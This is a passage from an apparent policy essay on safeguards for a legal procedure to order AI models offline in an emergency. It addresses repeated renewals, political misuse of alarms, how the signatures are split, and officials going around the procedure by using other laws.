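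The design is better protected against an overseer that keeps renewing an order. Both officials would need new evidence for each renewal, and after 18 days elected officials would have to vote. The overseer might try to avoid this by letting an order lapse and issuing another the same afternoon for a slightly different flaw. To prevent that, the law could count any new order against the same model within 90 days as a renewal, unless the danger was unrelated. Some defects take months to repair, as the 737 MAX showed. A halt that long should move into ordinary regulation, with full hearings, because an emergency procedure that lasts for months is likely to become normal in the way Gross describes.

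Political misuse is the hardest of the three to prevent. Mehta warns that officials could use a safety system to retaliate against a company that was out of favour, or to pressure it into working with intelligence agencies. In the imagined case, the tests on rival models would make it hard to invent a danger. But an overseer could follow every rule and still be unfair by investigating one company's alarms and ignoring another's. The log of alarms would help auditors notice this by letting them compare similar reports about different companies.

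These checks would be weaker if the president controlled both signatures, and weaker still if the president could also dismiss the head of the testing laboratory. Congress could use a laboratory outside the executive branch and give the second signature to a judge, who could be on call at night, as judges already are for urgent search warrants.

A government might still avoid this procedure by using another law, as Commerce did with export controls. The FRONTIER Act would only partly prevent this. Congress could instead require officials to meet the same deadlines for giving reasons, holding a hearing and ending the order whenever they order a model offline nationwide, whichever law they use.
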